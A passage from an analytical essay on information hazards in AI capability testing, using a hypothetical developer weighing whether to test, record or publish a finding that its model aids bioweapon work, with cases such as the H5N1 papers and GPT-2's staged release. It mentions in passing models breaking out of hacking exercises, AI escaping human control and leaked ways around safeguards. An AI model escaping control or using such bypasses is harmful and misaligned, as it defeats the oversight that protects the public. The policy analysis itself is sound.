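The question has become more pressing because, as CTC Sentinel points out, leaders of the AI industry are now sounding the alarm. It also argues that AI and synthetic biology will probably let well-educated terrorists make pathogens that earlier militants could not. If so, a terrorist who acted on a public warning today, as al-Zawahiri did, might get further than he did. The same warning might also persuade a government to prepare, so silence is a poor general rule. But an executive can say that a model needs strong safeguards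 without a demonstration like Cohen's with the bag of sugar.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread readily from person to person. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel with no legal power over journals, whether *Science* and *Nature* should publish the results.

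In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against full publication, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It wanted the journals to leave out whatever a reader would need to repeat the experiments. In March 2012 it reversed its position, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. Both papers were in print by 21 June, according to The Scientist's *Five Mutations Make H5N1 Airborne*.

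The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity gave its reasons in *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The majority no longer thought the papers would enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The researchers had clarified this point since December. According to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012), the editor of *Science* told journalists in a statement that the revised paper would make clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died. The board had also seen new, unpublished evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for a pandemic. It also feared that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be hiding useful information.

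The six dissenters, who had seen the same evidence, thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone misuse the research. They also doubted its benefit, because existing surveillance was unlikely to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

Both sides wanted a way to send the full details only to people with a legitimate need for them. No workable system existed, so the board had to choose between keeping the details from health officials and giving them to everyone. Such a system might well have changed some votes.

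The journals held the details back for only a few months. Fouchier had already described his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and the dispute over publication made it famous. Lewis and colleagues warn that a late attempt at secrecy can be worse than none, because attackers can learn from a public dispute which approaches experts fear most. Nobody has shown how much the papers helped surveillance or whether they brought anyone closer to building a weapon, and an absence of attacks would not prove that they didn't.

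Anyone who has to make such a judgment privately should worry about how quickly the board reversed itself. Its experts were unanimous in December, but by the end of March two thirds of them had changed their minds about the more worrying paper, largely because the authors had explained their results better. At Harrow, four people would be making the same kind of estimate with nobody outside to correct them.

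### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text, in February 2019. OpenAI feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, so it released only the smallest of four versions. Larger ones followed in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), came out in November. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the staged release was meant to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such models.

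*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that during those nine months OpenAI monitored public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation, and found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but no direct misuse. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. OpenAI thought press coverage of the launch had prompted the discussion. If so, its well-publicised caution had created a small attention hazard.

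The monitoring would miss skilled criminals and governments, because they do not plan operations on public forums. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The report also came out alongside the largest model, too early to cover how people used that model.

Meanwhile, other people rebuilt the model. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version, partly to show how easily an attacker could do the same. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also built one and planned to release it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. OpenAI conceded that it could no longer rely on obscurity because it had already described the model and released the smaller versions.

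Misuse may have been low because the delay worked, or because GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The second seems more likely, because the Brown students' copy was already available and no wave of machine-written propaganda followed. But OpenAI could not have known this in February, and it gave up fairly little by waiting nine months to find out.

Release practice has changed since then. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, and by the end anyone could download the model. OpenAI and Anthropic now generally keep their strongest models on their own computers and sell access, which lets them add safeguards or cut off a customer. Other developers still publish models for download, and nobody can recall those. By 2023 the leading laboratories were also growing warier of publishing research. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues noted in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that the head of DeepMind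 had suggested the field's open culture might have to end, and that Anthropic said it rarely published work on capabilities, to avoid speeding up progress. But developers now publish far more about dangerous capabilities than OpenAI did in 2019, when it had little to report beyond its monitoring, its partners' research and its own worries.

### Who gains more from a publication?

Both sides of the argument over GPT-2 borrowed terms and norms from software security. OpenAI called its plan an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security researchers' term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. One of the Brown students objected to a delay of several months because security researchers often wait only about one. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought that both sides had adopted these ideas without checking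 whether they applied to AI.

Their framework compares how much a publication helps people who want to cause harm with how much it helps people trying to prevent it. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or hearing it from other attackers. It also depends on whether they can understand it and have everything else they need. The people who gain most are therefore those of middling ability, who can use a finding but could not have made it. A state weapons laboratory may not need Harrow's report, and most cranks could do nothing with it, but a small group with some scientific training might gain a great deal.

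Defenders, too, may already know the information or be unable to use it. How much disclosure helps them also depends on how many people will start work on a solution, whether one exists, and how much it costs to get it to everyone who needs it.

For software flaws, the answers to nearly all of these questions favor disclosure. Programmers can often repair a flaw within weeks, the repair removes it completely, and many computers install the update automatically. Attackers could often have found the flaw anyway, so secrecy gains little. The case for disclosure is much weaker for physical locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system. The case can be weaker still in biology, because some viruses have resisted every attempt at a vaccine.

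Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably does less for security in AI than in software. Developers can fix a software flaw with an update, but they have no comparable way to protect readers from convincing fake text, such as GPT-2's. The conclusion is less persuasive for the hacking abilities of recent models, because the target is software that its makers can repair. Even then, the old timetable for disclosing flaws assumes that attackers need a while to find them. If a model can find flaws in hours, defenders may not have a month to fix them.

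They also rejected a common excuse for publishing, that somebody else will publish soon. If every group reasons this way, they all publish, even when they would all have preferred that nobody did. Researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This test usually favors restraint, but it also counts against secrecy. Harrow may think that one missing report will do no harm, but if every developer withheld its dangerous results, governments would have almost no information to act on.

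The framework has stated limits. It covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and public oversight of research. It also gives a list of questions but no numbers, so two honest people could go through the whole list and still disagree about Harrow.

### Do capability findings speed up AI?

A report may help a rival company even if it is useless to a terrorist. If Harrow announces that its model can carry out a long plan with little help, investors may put in more money and other developers may copy the design. Some people think that advanced AI could escape human control and that researchers need time to prevent this, so they consider faster progress a harm even if no reader has bad intentions.

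The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that studies this danger, acted on the worry in 2018. It announced that it would keep its results internal by default and publish one only after deciding that there was a good reason to. One reason for the policy was that a better understanding of how to make AI safe might also show people how to make it powerful. MIRI also hoped that its researchers would think more freely without having to ask whether each new idea was safe to share. Conjecture, a London company, published a similar policy in 2022. It sorted information into secret, private and public, with different rules about who could hear each kind. One of Conjecture's founders was Connor Leahy, the student who had decided not to release his copy of GPT-2 and had later helped to start EleutherAI, a group that did release language models.

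Wasil and colleagues set out the general case for this kind of secrecy. Open publication helps careless developers as well as careful ones, and even if nine developers in ten are careful, the tenth may build something dangerous. If twenty companies are in a close race, all of them feel pressure to cut corners. Publication, unlike silence, also cannot be undone. They acknowledged that secrecy can shut out people who would have spotted a fault, and that the argument rests on the large assumption that the leading companies are fairly responsible. If the leaders are careless, secrecy protects their lead and hides their carelessness.

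In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for sharing such information. He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, a team that tested models for dangerous abilities and was unsure how much to publish. He wanted the team to share its tasks, results and detailed impressions of what models did well and badly. He even favored sharing small improvements in the design of AI agents (models set up to carry out multi-step tasks) where these were hard to separate from the results.

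Christiano's argument about speed depends on two guesses. He thought that if improving agents now brought AI forward by one day, progress would later slow by about half a day, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. He also guessed that a day of preparation is worth perhaps twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, because researchers will have more realistic systems to study. On those figures, the half day gained later is worth as much as the day lost now, so the effects cancel out. Christiano was open to values from 0 to 0.9 of a day for the first guess. If the second stays at two, the result ranges from a loss of one day to a gain worth 0.8 of a day.

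If speed matters this little, the benefits of understanding AI can easily outweigh the harm from faster progress. Developers who underestimate a model will guard it badly, and politicians respond to evidence of what AI can do. Christiano also thought that published results mostly inform outsiders, since the people building the models already have a good sense of them. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

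The weak point is the assumption that each day of acceleration now gives back half a day later. Christiano mentioned that other people think the opposite, that progress now builds momentum and makes later progress even faster. Suppose each day of acceleration now loses another half-day later instead. The same calculation then gives a loss worth two days, and his ratio looks much too generous. He thought the previous ten years of AI counted against the momentum view, but he did not try to prove it. No one has measured how much a published test result changes what investors or researchers do, either.

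Both sides have since moved towards speaking publicly, though neither has exactly conceded. MIRI reported in 2020 that its private research had not gone as well as it hoped, and in 2024 it made public communication and policy its priority. Two of its leaders published a book in 2025 arguing that nobody should build superhuman AI. That position is consistent with keeping technical ideas private, but people who want governments to act need evidence about what AI can do, which was much of Christiano's point. Leahy has also campaigned publicly for limits on advanced AI. ARC Evals became an independent organisation called METR, which regularly publishes estimates of the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

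Christiano has the better argument about test results. A rival developer learns little from a score that it could not learn from its own tests, while a legislator learns a good deal. The argument is weaker for methods that improve a model's performance, because a rival can use them directly. It also doesn't apply to whether Harrow should publish material about weapons, because Christiano was writing about AI escaping human control and did not discuss recipes for making them.

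### What would change the estimate

Harrow could better estimate the value of silence by finding out how easily somebody else could make the same discovery. Lewis and colleagues observe that the significance of the answer depends on who the likely attackers are. A few sophisticated attackers will find an easy fact for themselves, so keeping it secret mainly hurts defenders. Secrecy may still help against a large number of unskilled attackers, since most of them may never discover even an easy fact.

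Rediscovery can also happen by accident. In May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, wrote a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element that could undergo fission. He had not realised that he was describing the easiest route to an atomic bomb, but Szilard persuaded him to hold the paper back. Within weeks two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process without seeing its connection to fission. Harrow's finding would be much easier to stumble on. Once the model is on sale, any customer can ask it questions, and the company's own biologist became suspicious only because a lab assistant was using it for ordinary work. So Harrow can't expect to hide for long that its model is good at biology. It has a better chance of keeping a particular method or dangerous answer secret.

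Leaks matter for a similar reason. The physicists' censorship eventually held, after Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors in the summer of 1940 to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. There were few editors, most of the authors shared his fear of Germany, and Breit expected to publish their papers eventually with the original dates, so that nobody would lose credit. An AI company, by contrast, has staff who change jobs and contractors who work for its rivals. If Harrow's secret is likely to get out within a year, the choice depends on what defenders could do with that year. If it leaks before any of them has heard it, attackers get a head start.

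Defenders can act quickly on a private warning when one company, or a few, can fix the problem. SecureBio's private warning about GPT-6.2 Astra let OpenAI correct the model before release, which achieved nearly everything that publication could have. The same was true when Microsoft's Paraphrase Project warned DNA suppliers about a gap in their screening. A vaccine or a new drug takes years and many laboratories, so a private warning to one of them may not be enough. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus could kill vaccinated mice. Some of the experts whose views Lewis and colleagues describe said the paper prompted work on drugs against smallpox, while others thought the researchers should never have published it.

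Secrecy can also keep defenders from learning that a threat is smaller than they thought. In 2013 scientists reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no treatment existed, which limited how many laboratories could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original claims, including the claim that existing antitoxins did not work.

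## When does risk to other people justify not investigating?

The scientists who withheld the botulinum sequence already had it. Harrow could go further and never run its test, so that it would have no result to publish or leak. *Non-inquiry* means a deliberate decision like this not to find something out.

### The argument for not looking

The best case for non-inquiry at Harrow has four premises:

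1. If Harrow tests its model, it may learn something that would help someone do serious harm to other people.
2. That knowledge would probably escape from the company.
3. Neither better security beforehand nor any repair afterwards could contain the harm.
4. Not knowing would cost other people less than the escape would.

If all four are true, Harrow should not run the test. This argument concerns only what Harrow would learn. A test can also be dangerous in itself, as when an altered virus escapes from a laboratory or a model breaks out of a hacking exercise. That danger is a reason to make the test safer, and would be even if nobody learned anything from it.

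People who argue against investigating a dangerous capability because the findings could harm others tend to focus on how dangerous the knowledge is, which is usually the easiest part to believe. Whether the knowledge would escape depends partly on the company that holds it. A company that keeps its results on an open shared drive may be right that they will leak, but the obvious remedy is to restrict access to the drive. The harm from not investigating is harder to see than the harm from a leak, because the victims of an untested model may never learn that a test would have protected them.

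Scientific bodies have accepted that some research should not be done, but in terms too weak to settle Harrow's case. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* describes a 2005 statement, endorsed by the science academies of more than 60 countries, that scientists should refuse research with "only harmful consequences for humankind". Hardly any research fits that description, and Harrow's test doesn't, since a positive result would tell the company what to guard against. Miller and Selgelid (2008), in *Ethical and philosophical consideration of the dual-use dilemma in the biological sciences*, went further, writing that scientists should sometimes avoid a project when the potential for harmful misuse is great, but Harrow would need to know when.

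### May researchers ignore how others use their work?

Some scientists have denied that misuse is their concern. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American atomic bomb project, said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead, and argue about what to do with it once it works. Roger Guillemin, a Nobel laureate, said in response to a magazine story about cruise missiles that the misuse of knowledge was a matter for politicians, engineers and technologists. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas (2014) called this view *scientific isolationism* and looked for an argument to support it, but found none that helps when the risk of misuse is clear and severe.

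Isolationists can say that knowledge is valuable in itself. Douglas replied that this makes it one value among several, because if it always outranked the others, governments should pay for hospitals and schools only to the extent that they helped science. He and Julian Savulescu had given a starker example earlier, in *Synthetic biology and the ethics of knowledge*. They asked readers to imagine knowledge that made destroying humanity cheap and easy, and therefore extremely likely. They thought that no amount of intrinsic value could outweigh that risk. This seems right, so not investigating can be justified in principle, although few real findings come close to their example.

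Few people would let a government sell weapons to rebels in a civil war without considering where the weapons might end up, even though the government doesn't know. The same objection applies when isolationists also appeal to uncertainty about what an experiment will show or who will use the result.

Another argument for investigating is that somebody else will make the discovery anyway. Douglas pointed out that after the dispute over the bird flu papers, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other researchers agreed in January 2012 to a 60-day pause on making H5N1 viruses more transmissible. Any of them could have broken the agreement, yet the pause lasted a year, which might be long enough to write new rules or prepare a defence. He added that people can have a reason not to take part in a collective wrong even if their own contribution makes no difference, as many people believe about climate change.

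Douglas took most seriously the idea of a division of moral labour. A lawyer fights for her client and leaves it to the courts to ensure just verdicts. Scientists might likewise pursue the truth and leave regulators to watch for misuse. This works only if regulators watch for it. He noted that most ethics committees examined how researchers treated human subjects and had no instructions to consider what others might do with the results. Even under good regulators, he thought, scientists should make at least a cursory check when the danger is obvious.

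Douglas compared researchers with manufacturers. Most people think that a firm making weapons, or cleaning products that criminals can turn into illegal drugs, should consider what its buyers might do with them, and he used this to show that researchers should consider the misuse of their findings. But Harrow is a manufacturer as well as a researcher. If it has to consider how people might misuse a test result, it also has to consider how they might misuse the model, and it can hardly do that without some idea of the model's capabilities.

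A more modest defense of free inquiry than isolationism is that nobody can be trusted to identify knowledge too dangerous to seek. Bostrom quoted Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that people gain status and power from having access to secrets, and argued that a country would be stronger militarily if it adopted openness in peacetime, even if other countries did not.

Douglas and Savulescu wanted ethicists to develop an "ethics of knowledge" that would cover decisions to seek knowledge as well as to spread it. They described three tests it might use, and did not choose between them. A *precautionary* test allows research only if it carries no serious risk of harm. A *harm-benefit* test allows it if the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms. A *proactionary* test allows it unless there is a clear and immediate risk of misuse.

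Harrow's evaluation might well fail the precautionary test, because a serious risk is easy to imagine, but so would releasing an untested model. A company that applies this test to the evaluation and the looser proactionary test to the release is being stricter about the activity that earns it no money.

It also matters who applies the test. Douglas and Savulescu distinguished between letting scientists handle the risk as they see fit, requiring them to assess it but letting them decide what to do, and sending some projects to an independent body. *Whose ethics of knowledge?* (2012), a reply to their article, warned that an ethics of knowledge raises serious problems of procedural and substantive justice. The procedural problem is clear in Harrow's case, because the people at risk would have no say.

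### Kitcher's duty to refrain

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *Constraints on Free Inquiry* that scientists can have a moral duty not to investigate something. He was writing about research into whether race or sex explains differences in intelligence and behaviour. He argued that the evidence in this field is hard to interpret and that many people privately lean towards believing in natural inequality, so weak evidence for it gets more credit than it deserves. Since the skull-measurers of the nineteenth century, he said, one claim of this kind after another had won wide acceptance until painstaking work exposed how little supported it. Such claims also harm people who are already badly off. He concluded that scientists ought not to do this research, because it is unlikely to produce knowledge and likely to hurt those people. *The Ethics of Inquiry and Engagement* describes this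 as a duty to refrain whatever the results are likely to be.

Kitcher argued that the same reasoning would not have stopped Galileo or Darwin, because they contradicted what nearly everyone around them believed, so the bias ran against their conclusions. A modern researcher who claims to have found racial differences contradicts most academics but agrees with a prejudice that many voters and officials hold in private. Kitcher also argued that the duty to protect people whose lives already go badly is much less controversial than a duty of scientists to seek the truth. He held that no right to free inquiry exists where using it would unfairly add to the burdens of the disadvantaged.

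He also considered the worry that exceptions to free inquiry will spread. He answered that researchers should abandon a line of research only when the harm is clear, and give free inquiry the benefit of any doubt. This rule is sensible for a scientific community but less reassuring inside a single company, where the people deciding whether the harm is clear are also under pressure to meet a release date.

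*Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry* (2022) rejects the argument because some of its key premises "fail to convince". *Two Millian Arguments* contrasts Kitcher's position with that of the philosopher Helen Longino, who held that a community can overcome bias by openly criticizing its hypotheses and the assumptions behind them. On her view, biased research is a reason for more discussion. This is a good reply when the danger comes from a mistake that critics can correct, but not when it comes from a recipe for a weapon, which is more dangerous if it has survived expert criticism.

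Kitcher's argument doesn't transfer well to Harrow for much the same reason. He feared that people would too easily believe false conclusions, whereas an information hazard comes from true ones. If people at Harrow are biased, it is probably toward believing that the model is safe, which is a reason to test more. Also, the people Kitcher wanted to protect are better off if the research never happens, but leaving Harrow's model untested doesn't make the strangers it might endanger any safer.

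Two of Kitcher's secondary points apply better. He opposed an official ban on the research he criticised, because people would conclude that the authorities already knew the truth and were hiding it. If people learned that Harrow had refused to test whether its model could help with weapons, most would probably assume that it feared the answer. An attacker might assume so too, in which case even the decision not to test would be a signaling hazard.

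He also doubted that scientists could police themselves, because people drawn to a forbidden subject will sincerely find reasons to think the argument against it does not apply to them. At Harrow the temptation is the opposite, since a manager who wants to release on time will, perhaps sincerely, find the case for not investigating more persuasive than it is.

### Who has to stay ignorant?

Miller (2018), in *Dual Use Science and Technology, Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, writes that people should restrict dangerous scientific knowledge where possible, or perhaps not acquire it at all. He concludes that there ought to be "a degree of collective scientific ignorance". Peels (2017), in the encyclopedia article *Ignorance*, reports that quite a few philosophers of technology also want societies to aim for ignorance of some technologies, such as ways of making weapons of mass destruction.

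However, Miller added that the ignorance should exist "at least among members of the general population". The public can remain ignorant of how to build a nuclear weapon while a few thousand specialists know. If public ignorance is enough, his conclusion gives Harrow a reason to restrict its findings but no particular reason not to investigate.

He also treated dual-use research, which people can use for great good or great harm, as a *collective* responsibility. Universities, firms and armed forces produce scientific knowledge together, so they have to cooperate to limit the danger. Likewise, no company can keep a capability unknown on its own. If Harrow skips its test and five rivals with similar models run theirs, the knowledge will exist anyway, and Harrow just won't have it. Not investigating protects the public only if everyone who could find the answer holds back, including every customer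 once the model is released.

Schwenkenbecher, a philosopher who writes about ignorance in groups, holds that when a group fails to act because it did not know something, it is to blame if it violated a collective obligation to know. Harrow seems to have such an obligation because it made the model, will profit from it, and controls who else can test it before release. People would likewise blame a ferry company for leaks it didn't know about if it had never inspected its hulls.

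### Putting numbers on the choice

Douglas's *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem* uses an invented case to show how a harm-benefit test might compare harms with benefits. A scientist is deciding whether to study how a flu virus could start spreading through the air between people. The project has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5% chance of helping terrorists kill 100,000 people. On average it saves 2,500 lives and causes 5,000 deaths, a net loss of 2,500 lives, so the scientist should not start.

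The answer depends heavily on the figures. If the chance of an attack were 2%, the expected deaths would fall to 2,000 and the project would save 500 lives on balance. Nobody can estimate the chance of a terrorist attack well enough to tell 2% from 5%. Douglas accepted that such estimates will often be wrong. He also noted that no single scale captures everything that matters, including fairness and privacy, and that the people doing the calculation may exaggerate whatever affects them personally. He added that the work takes time and expertise, that a cautious person might reasonably turn down a gamble even when its average result is no worse than doing nothing, and that many people think a scientist who only foresees a terrorist's crime is less responsible for it than the terrorist. He did not try to settle these disputes, but argued that expected value is still a useful starting point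 and that anyone who departs from it should have to explain why.

His scientist has only two options, but Harrow has at least four. Let *B* be the harm averted because somebody knows about the capability, *q* the chance that a misuser gains from the finding, and *H* the extra harm if that happens. The net value of each option is *B* − *q* × *H*. The figures below are illustrative and assume that the model has the capability. *H* is 200 units of harm in every case.

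| Option | *B* | *q* | *q* × *H* | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate and publish in full | 70 | 0.5 | 100 | −30 |
| Investigate and keep a restricted record | 60 | 0.05 | 10 | +50 |
| Investigate and keep no record | 15 | 0.02 | 4 | +11 |
| Do not look | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full publication averts the most harm because it reaches every possible defender, but it also gives misusers an even chance of benefiting. A restricted record, which only vetted people can read, keeps most of the benefit because few people can fix the model and most of them work at Harrow. Without a record, the benefit is much smaller because nobody can check or build on what the testers remember.

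On these figures, Harrow would do better not to investigate than to publish everything, but it would do better than either by investigating and restricting the answer. A hazard can therefore justify not publishing without justifying not investigating. Someone who concludes from "we could never publish this" that "we had better not find out" has overlooked the two options with positive values.

If Harrow's security is so poor that *q* for the restricted record rises to 0.4, the record's value falls to −20. Any *q* above 0.3 makes it worse than not looking. Investigating without keeping a record would still be worth 11 if the poor security affected only files. If attackers could also read staff messages, and this raised *q* for the unrecorded investigation above 0.075, not looking would become the best of the four options.

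The result also changes if nobody can act on the finding. With *B* at zero, the restricted record is worth −10 and the unrecorded investigation −4, so it is better not to investigate. An outside academic might face this situation after noticing that a model could give dangerous help when it is already on thousands of private computers and can't be withdrawn. Even then, a warning might persuade a government to tighten the screening of DNA orders. A developer that has not yet released its model can nearly always do something, even if it can only postpone the release.

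Finally, the harm, *H*, might be much greater than 200. With the other figures unchanged, the restricted record stops being worthwhile when *H* passes 1,200, and every form of investigation then does more harm than good. Douglas and Savulescu's imaginary knowledge of how to destroy humanity would be far above that threshold. But a company can't justify not investigating just by assuming a larger *H*. A capability that could do six times as much harm if a finding leaked could probably also do more harm if the model went on sale unexamined, so *B* should rise too.

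Harrow is testing because it does not know whether its model has the capability. This uncertainty affects the size of the values in the table more than their order. If the chance is one in ten and a negative result changes nothing, every value shrinks to a tenth and the restricted record is still the best option. The test costs the same however unlikely the danger is, so Harrow might reasonably skip an expensive test for a remote danger. Its reason would then be to save money, and it should say so rather than cite an information hazard.

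### When the developer means to release the model

The value of zero for not looking is a reference point and doesn't mean that ignorance is harmless. In his flu example, Douglas stipulated that nobody else would make the discovery, so the scientist could rule out the attack by not starting. In real life, he pointed out, somebody else might make the discovery, so not starting would exchange one gamble for another.

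The flu scientist's project would produce the dangerous knowledge, whereas a developer tests a model that already exists. If Harrow's model can help with a weapon, it gained that ability in training, and Harrow is about to offer it to anyone who will pay. If Harrow doesn't test the model, the ability will still be there, and Harrow will not be the first to find it.

Suppose that releasing the model untested would do an expected 80 units of harm, which the zero in the table doesn't show. If Harrow investigates and keeps a restricted record, it averts 60 of those units and adds 10 through the risk of a leak, so the public faces 30 instead of 80. If Harrow instead never releases the model and guards it well, the test has almost no harm to avert, and the small risk of a leak may be enough to make it a bad idea. Not investigating is therefore harder to defend when a model is three weeks from launch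 than when nobody is going to use it.

A planned release also lowers *q*, because *q* should count only the misusers who gain something they would not otherwise have. Someone who can learn what the model does by querying it for a few hours gains little from a stolen test score. But a leaked way around the safeguards would still help people who could not have found it themselves.

If users find the capability first, they have no obligation to report it. An honest customer might tell Harrow, but an attacker would keep quiet and continue using it. The attacker would then know what to ask for, and Harrow would have built its safeguards without that knowledge.

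A developer that sincerely believes the test is too dangerous can consistently either keep the model to itself or protect it as though the test had come out badly. Anthropic partly follows the second approach. It treats its recent models as having crossed a threshold even though it cannot be sure they have, although it also tests them. If Harrow would install the same strong safeguards whatever the result, the test changes few decisions and *B* is small.

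The most defensible way for a developer to avoid investigating a dangerous capability is to assume the model has it and add safeguards, which protects the public without producing a hazardous finding. But safeguards against a danger that nobody has examined may block the wrong questions. They are also expensive and annoy honest users, so managers will want to relax them if years pass without evidence that the danger exists. And this defence only holds if the developer has actually put the safeguards in place, because a developer that neither tests nor protects leaves other people to bear the risk.

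### The unilateralist's curse

Harrow may worry less about burglars than about leaks by its own staff. Once ten people know a secret, any one of them can decide that it should be public. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explained why this is more dangerous than it looks, even if all ten are careful and well-meaning.

Bostrom and colleagues imagined a team working on an HIV vaccine that accidentally creates an airborne form of the virus. Most of the team think that publishing would be too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. Nobody acts selfishly, and the team's average judgment may be excellent, but the member most optimistic about publication decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues called this the *unilateralist's curse*, after the "winner's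 curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

Suppose that disclosure would do harm, that *N* people can each disclose, and that each has an independent probability *p* of wrongly thinking it would do good. The chance that at least one of them discloses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If ten people each have a 10% chance of error, the chance of disclosure is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

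This assumes that they make their mistakes independently. If all ten would be wrong on the same occasions, because they had read the same memo, the chance would be only 10%. Real colleagues are presumably somewhere in between. Even a group of four has about a 50% chance of a wrong disclosure in one case that Bostrom and colleagues worked out, where a typical error of judgment is as large as the harm that disclosure would do.

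Their remedy is a *principle of conformity*: people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They can pool their evidence, although when the dispute is about spreading information, they may disagree about whether to share it with everyone concerned. They can demand a higher expected benefit before acting. In the model, where a typical error is one unit, each of two people should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1. Or they can let the group decide, as American microbiologists did in 1974, when they stopped work on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the following February agreed on guidelines. Majority voting did well in the model, but even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because height is unrelated to optimism.

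The best-known objection concerns whistleblowers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of the other people with access to them presumably thought that leaking was wrong. If he had followed the principle and imagined a vote among his colleagues, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues admitted that it is not at all clear that history would have gone better if everyone had followed their principle. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, emphasizes that admission. Bostrom and his co-authors answered that people may remember the mavericks who were right and forget the others, and that an imaginary vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted Ellsberg to leak the papers.

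The curse gives Harrow a good reason to limit how many people know a dangerous result and to settle in advance who may release it. If each person has a 10% chance of error, reducing the group from ten people to four lowers the chance of a wrong disclosure from 65% to 34%. The curse is a much weaker reason not to investigate. Every investigation leaves at least one person who could disclose the result, but if only that person knows, there are no more optimistic colleagues who might release it.

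### Can a company that keeps quiet make the opposite mistake?

Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that the curse also works in reverse, when any one person can block something good. The most pessimistic party then decides for everyone. In Norse mythology, the goddess Hel promised to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused, so he stayed in the underworld. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council can likewise veto a resolution that all the others support. If ten people can each veto a disclosure that would do good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly doing so, the chance that somebody blocks it is again 65%.

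Before the release, only Harrow can disclose what its model does. If it wrongly withholds a finding, it has made a mistake, but this is not strictly the reversed curse, because there is no group whose most pessimistic member could decide the outcome. With a single decision-maker, *N* is 1 and the formula gives the original 10%.

When many people hold a piece of useful information, it hardly matters if one or two are too cautious, because someone else will probably share it. But if a sole holder wrongly keeps it secret, it stays secret until the holder changes its mind or somebody else makes the discovery. If the would-be holder never investigates, it will have no finding to reconsider sharing.

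The reversed curse can also occur inside the company. Suppose that Harrow lets the biologist, the head of security, the lawyer and the chief executive each block a report to the government. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a report that would do good, there is a 34% chance that the government never receives it. Companies add sign-offs like these as a precaution, but each one makes the report less likely to be sent. Giving four people a veto over the test itself likewise makes the test less likely to be run.

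The model also assumes that everyone cares only about the common good and is equally likely to err in either direction. Harrow's errors probably lean one way, because its launch date gives it a motive to overestimate the danger of knowing. Bostrom and colleagues accepted that their principle would worsen the bias in a group already biased against acting alone. A developer that cites the curse as a reason not to disclose or investigate something therefore has to consider in which direction its own interests bias its judgment.

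They suggested that someone able to spoil a plan should consider what would happen if they were the most pessimistic person involved and everyone else wanted to go ahead. They also raised the idea of a vote, real or imaginary, among everyone the decision affects. In Harrow's case, that would be the strangers a weapon might kill. They would probably vote against publishing a working method. It is much harder to imagine them voting for Harrow to sell the model without first finding out whether it could help someone kill them.

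## Can a developer investigate but leave the finding out of its records?

Suppose Harrow runs its test after all and finds that the model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon. The biologist, the head of security, the lawyer and the chief executive all know, and the lawyer proposes that nobody write it down. In the earlier worked example, an unrecorded investigation did better than no investigation but much worse than a restricted record. Those figures were invented, though, and the lawyer has some real arguments.

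### The case for writing nothing down

A thief who breaks into Harrow's network can copy a forty-page report in seconds, including details that no witness would remember. An employee can forward it to a journalist or a friend. If somebody sues the company, a court can subpoena the report, and documents used at trial can become public. The report might also end up in the training data for Harrow's next model, where a correct answer could teach that model the knowledge the testers were checking for. An AI assistant that searches company files for staff could also repeat the finding to somebody who was never supposed to see it.

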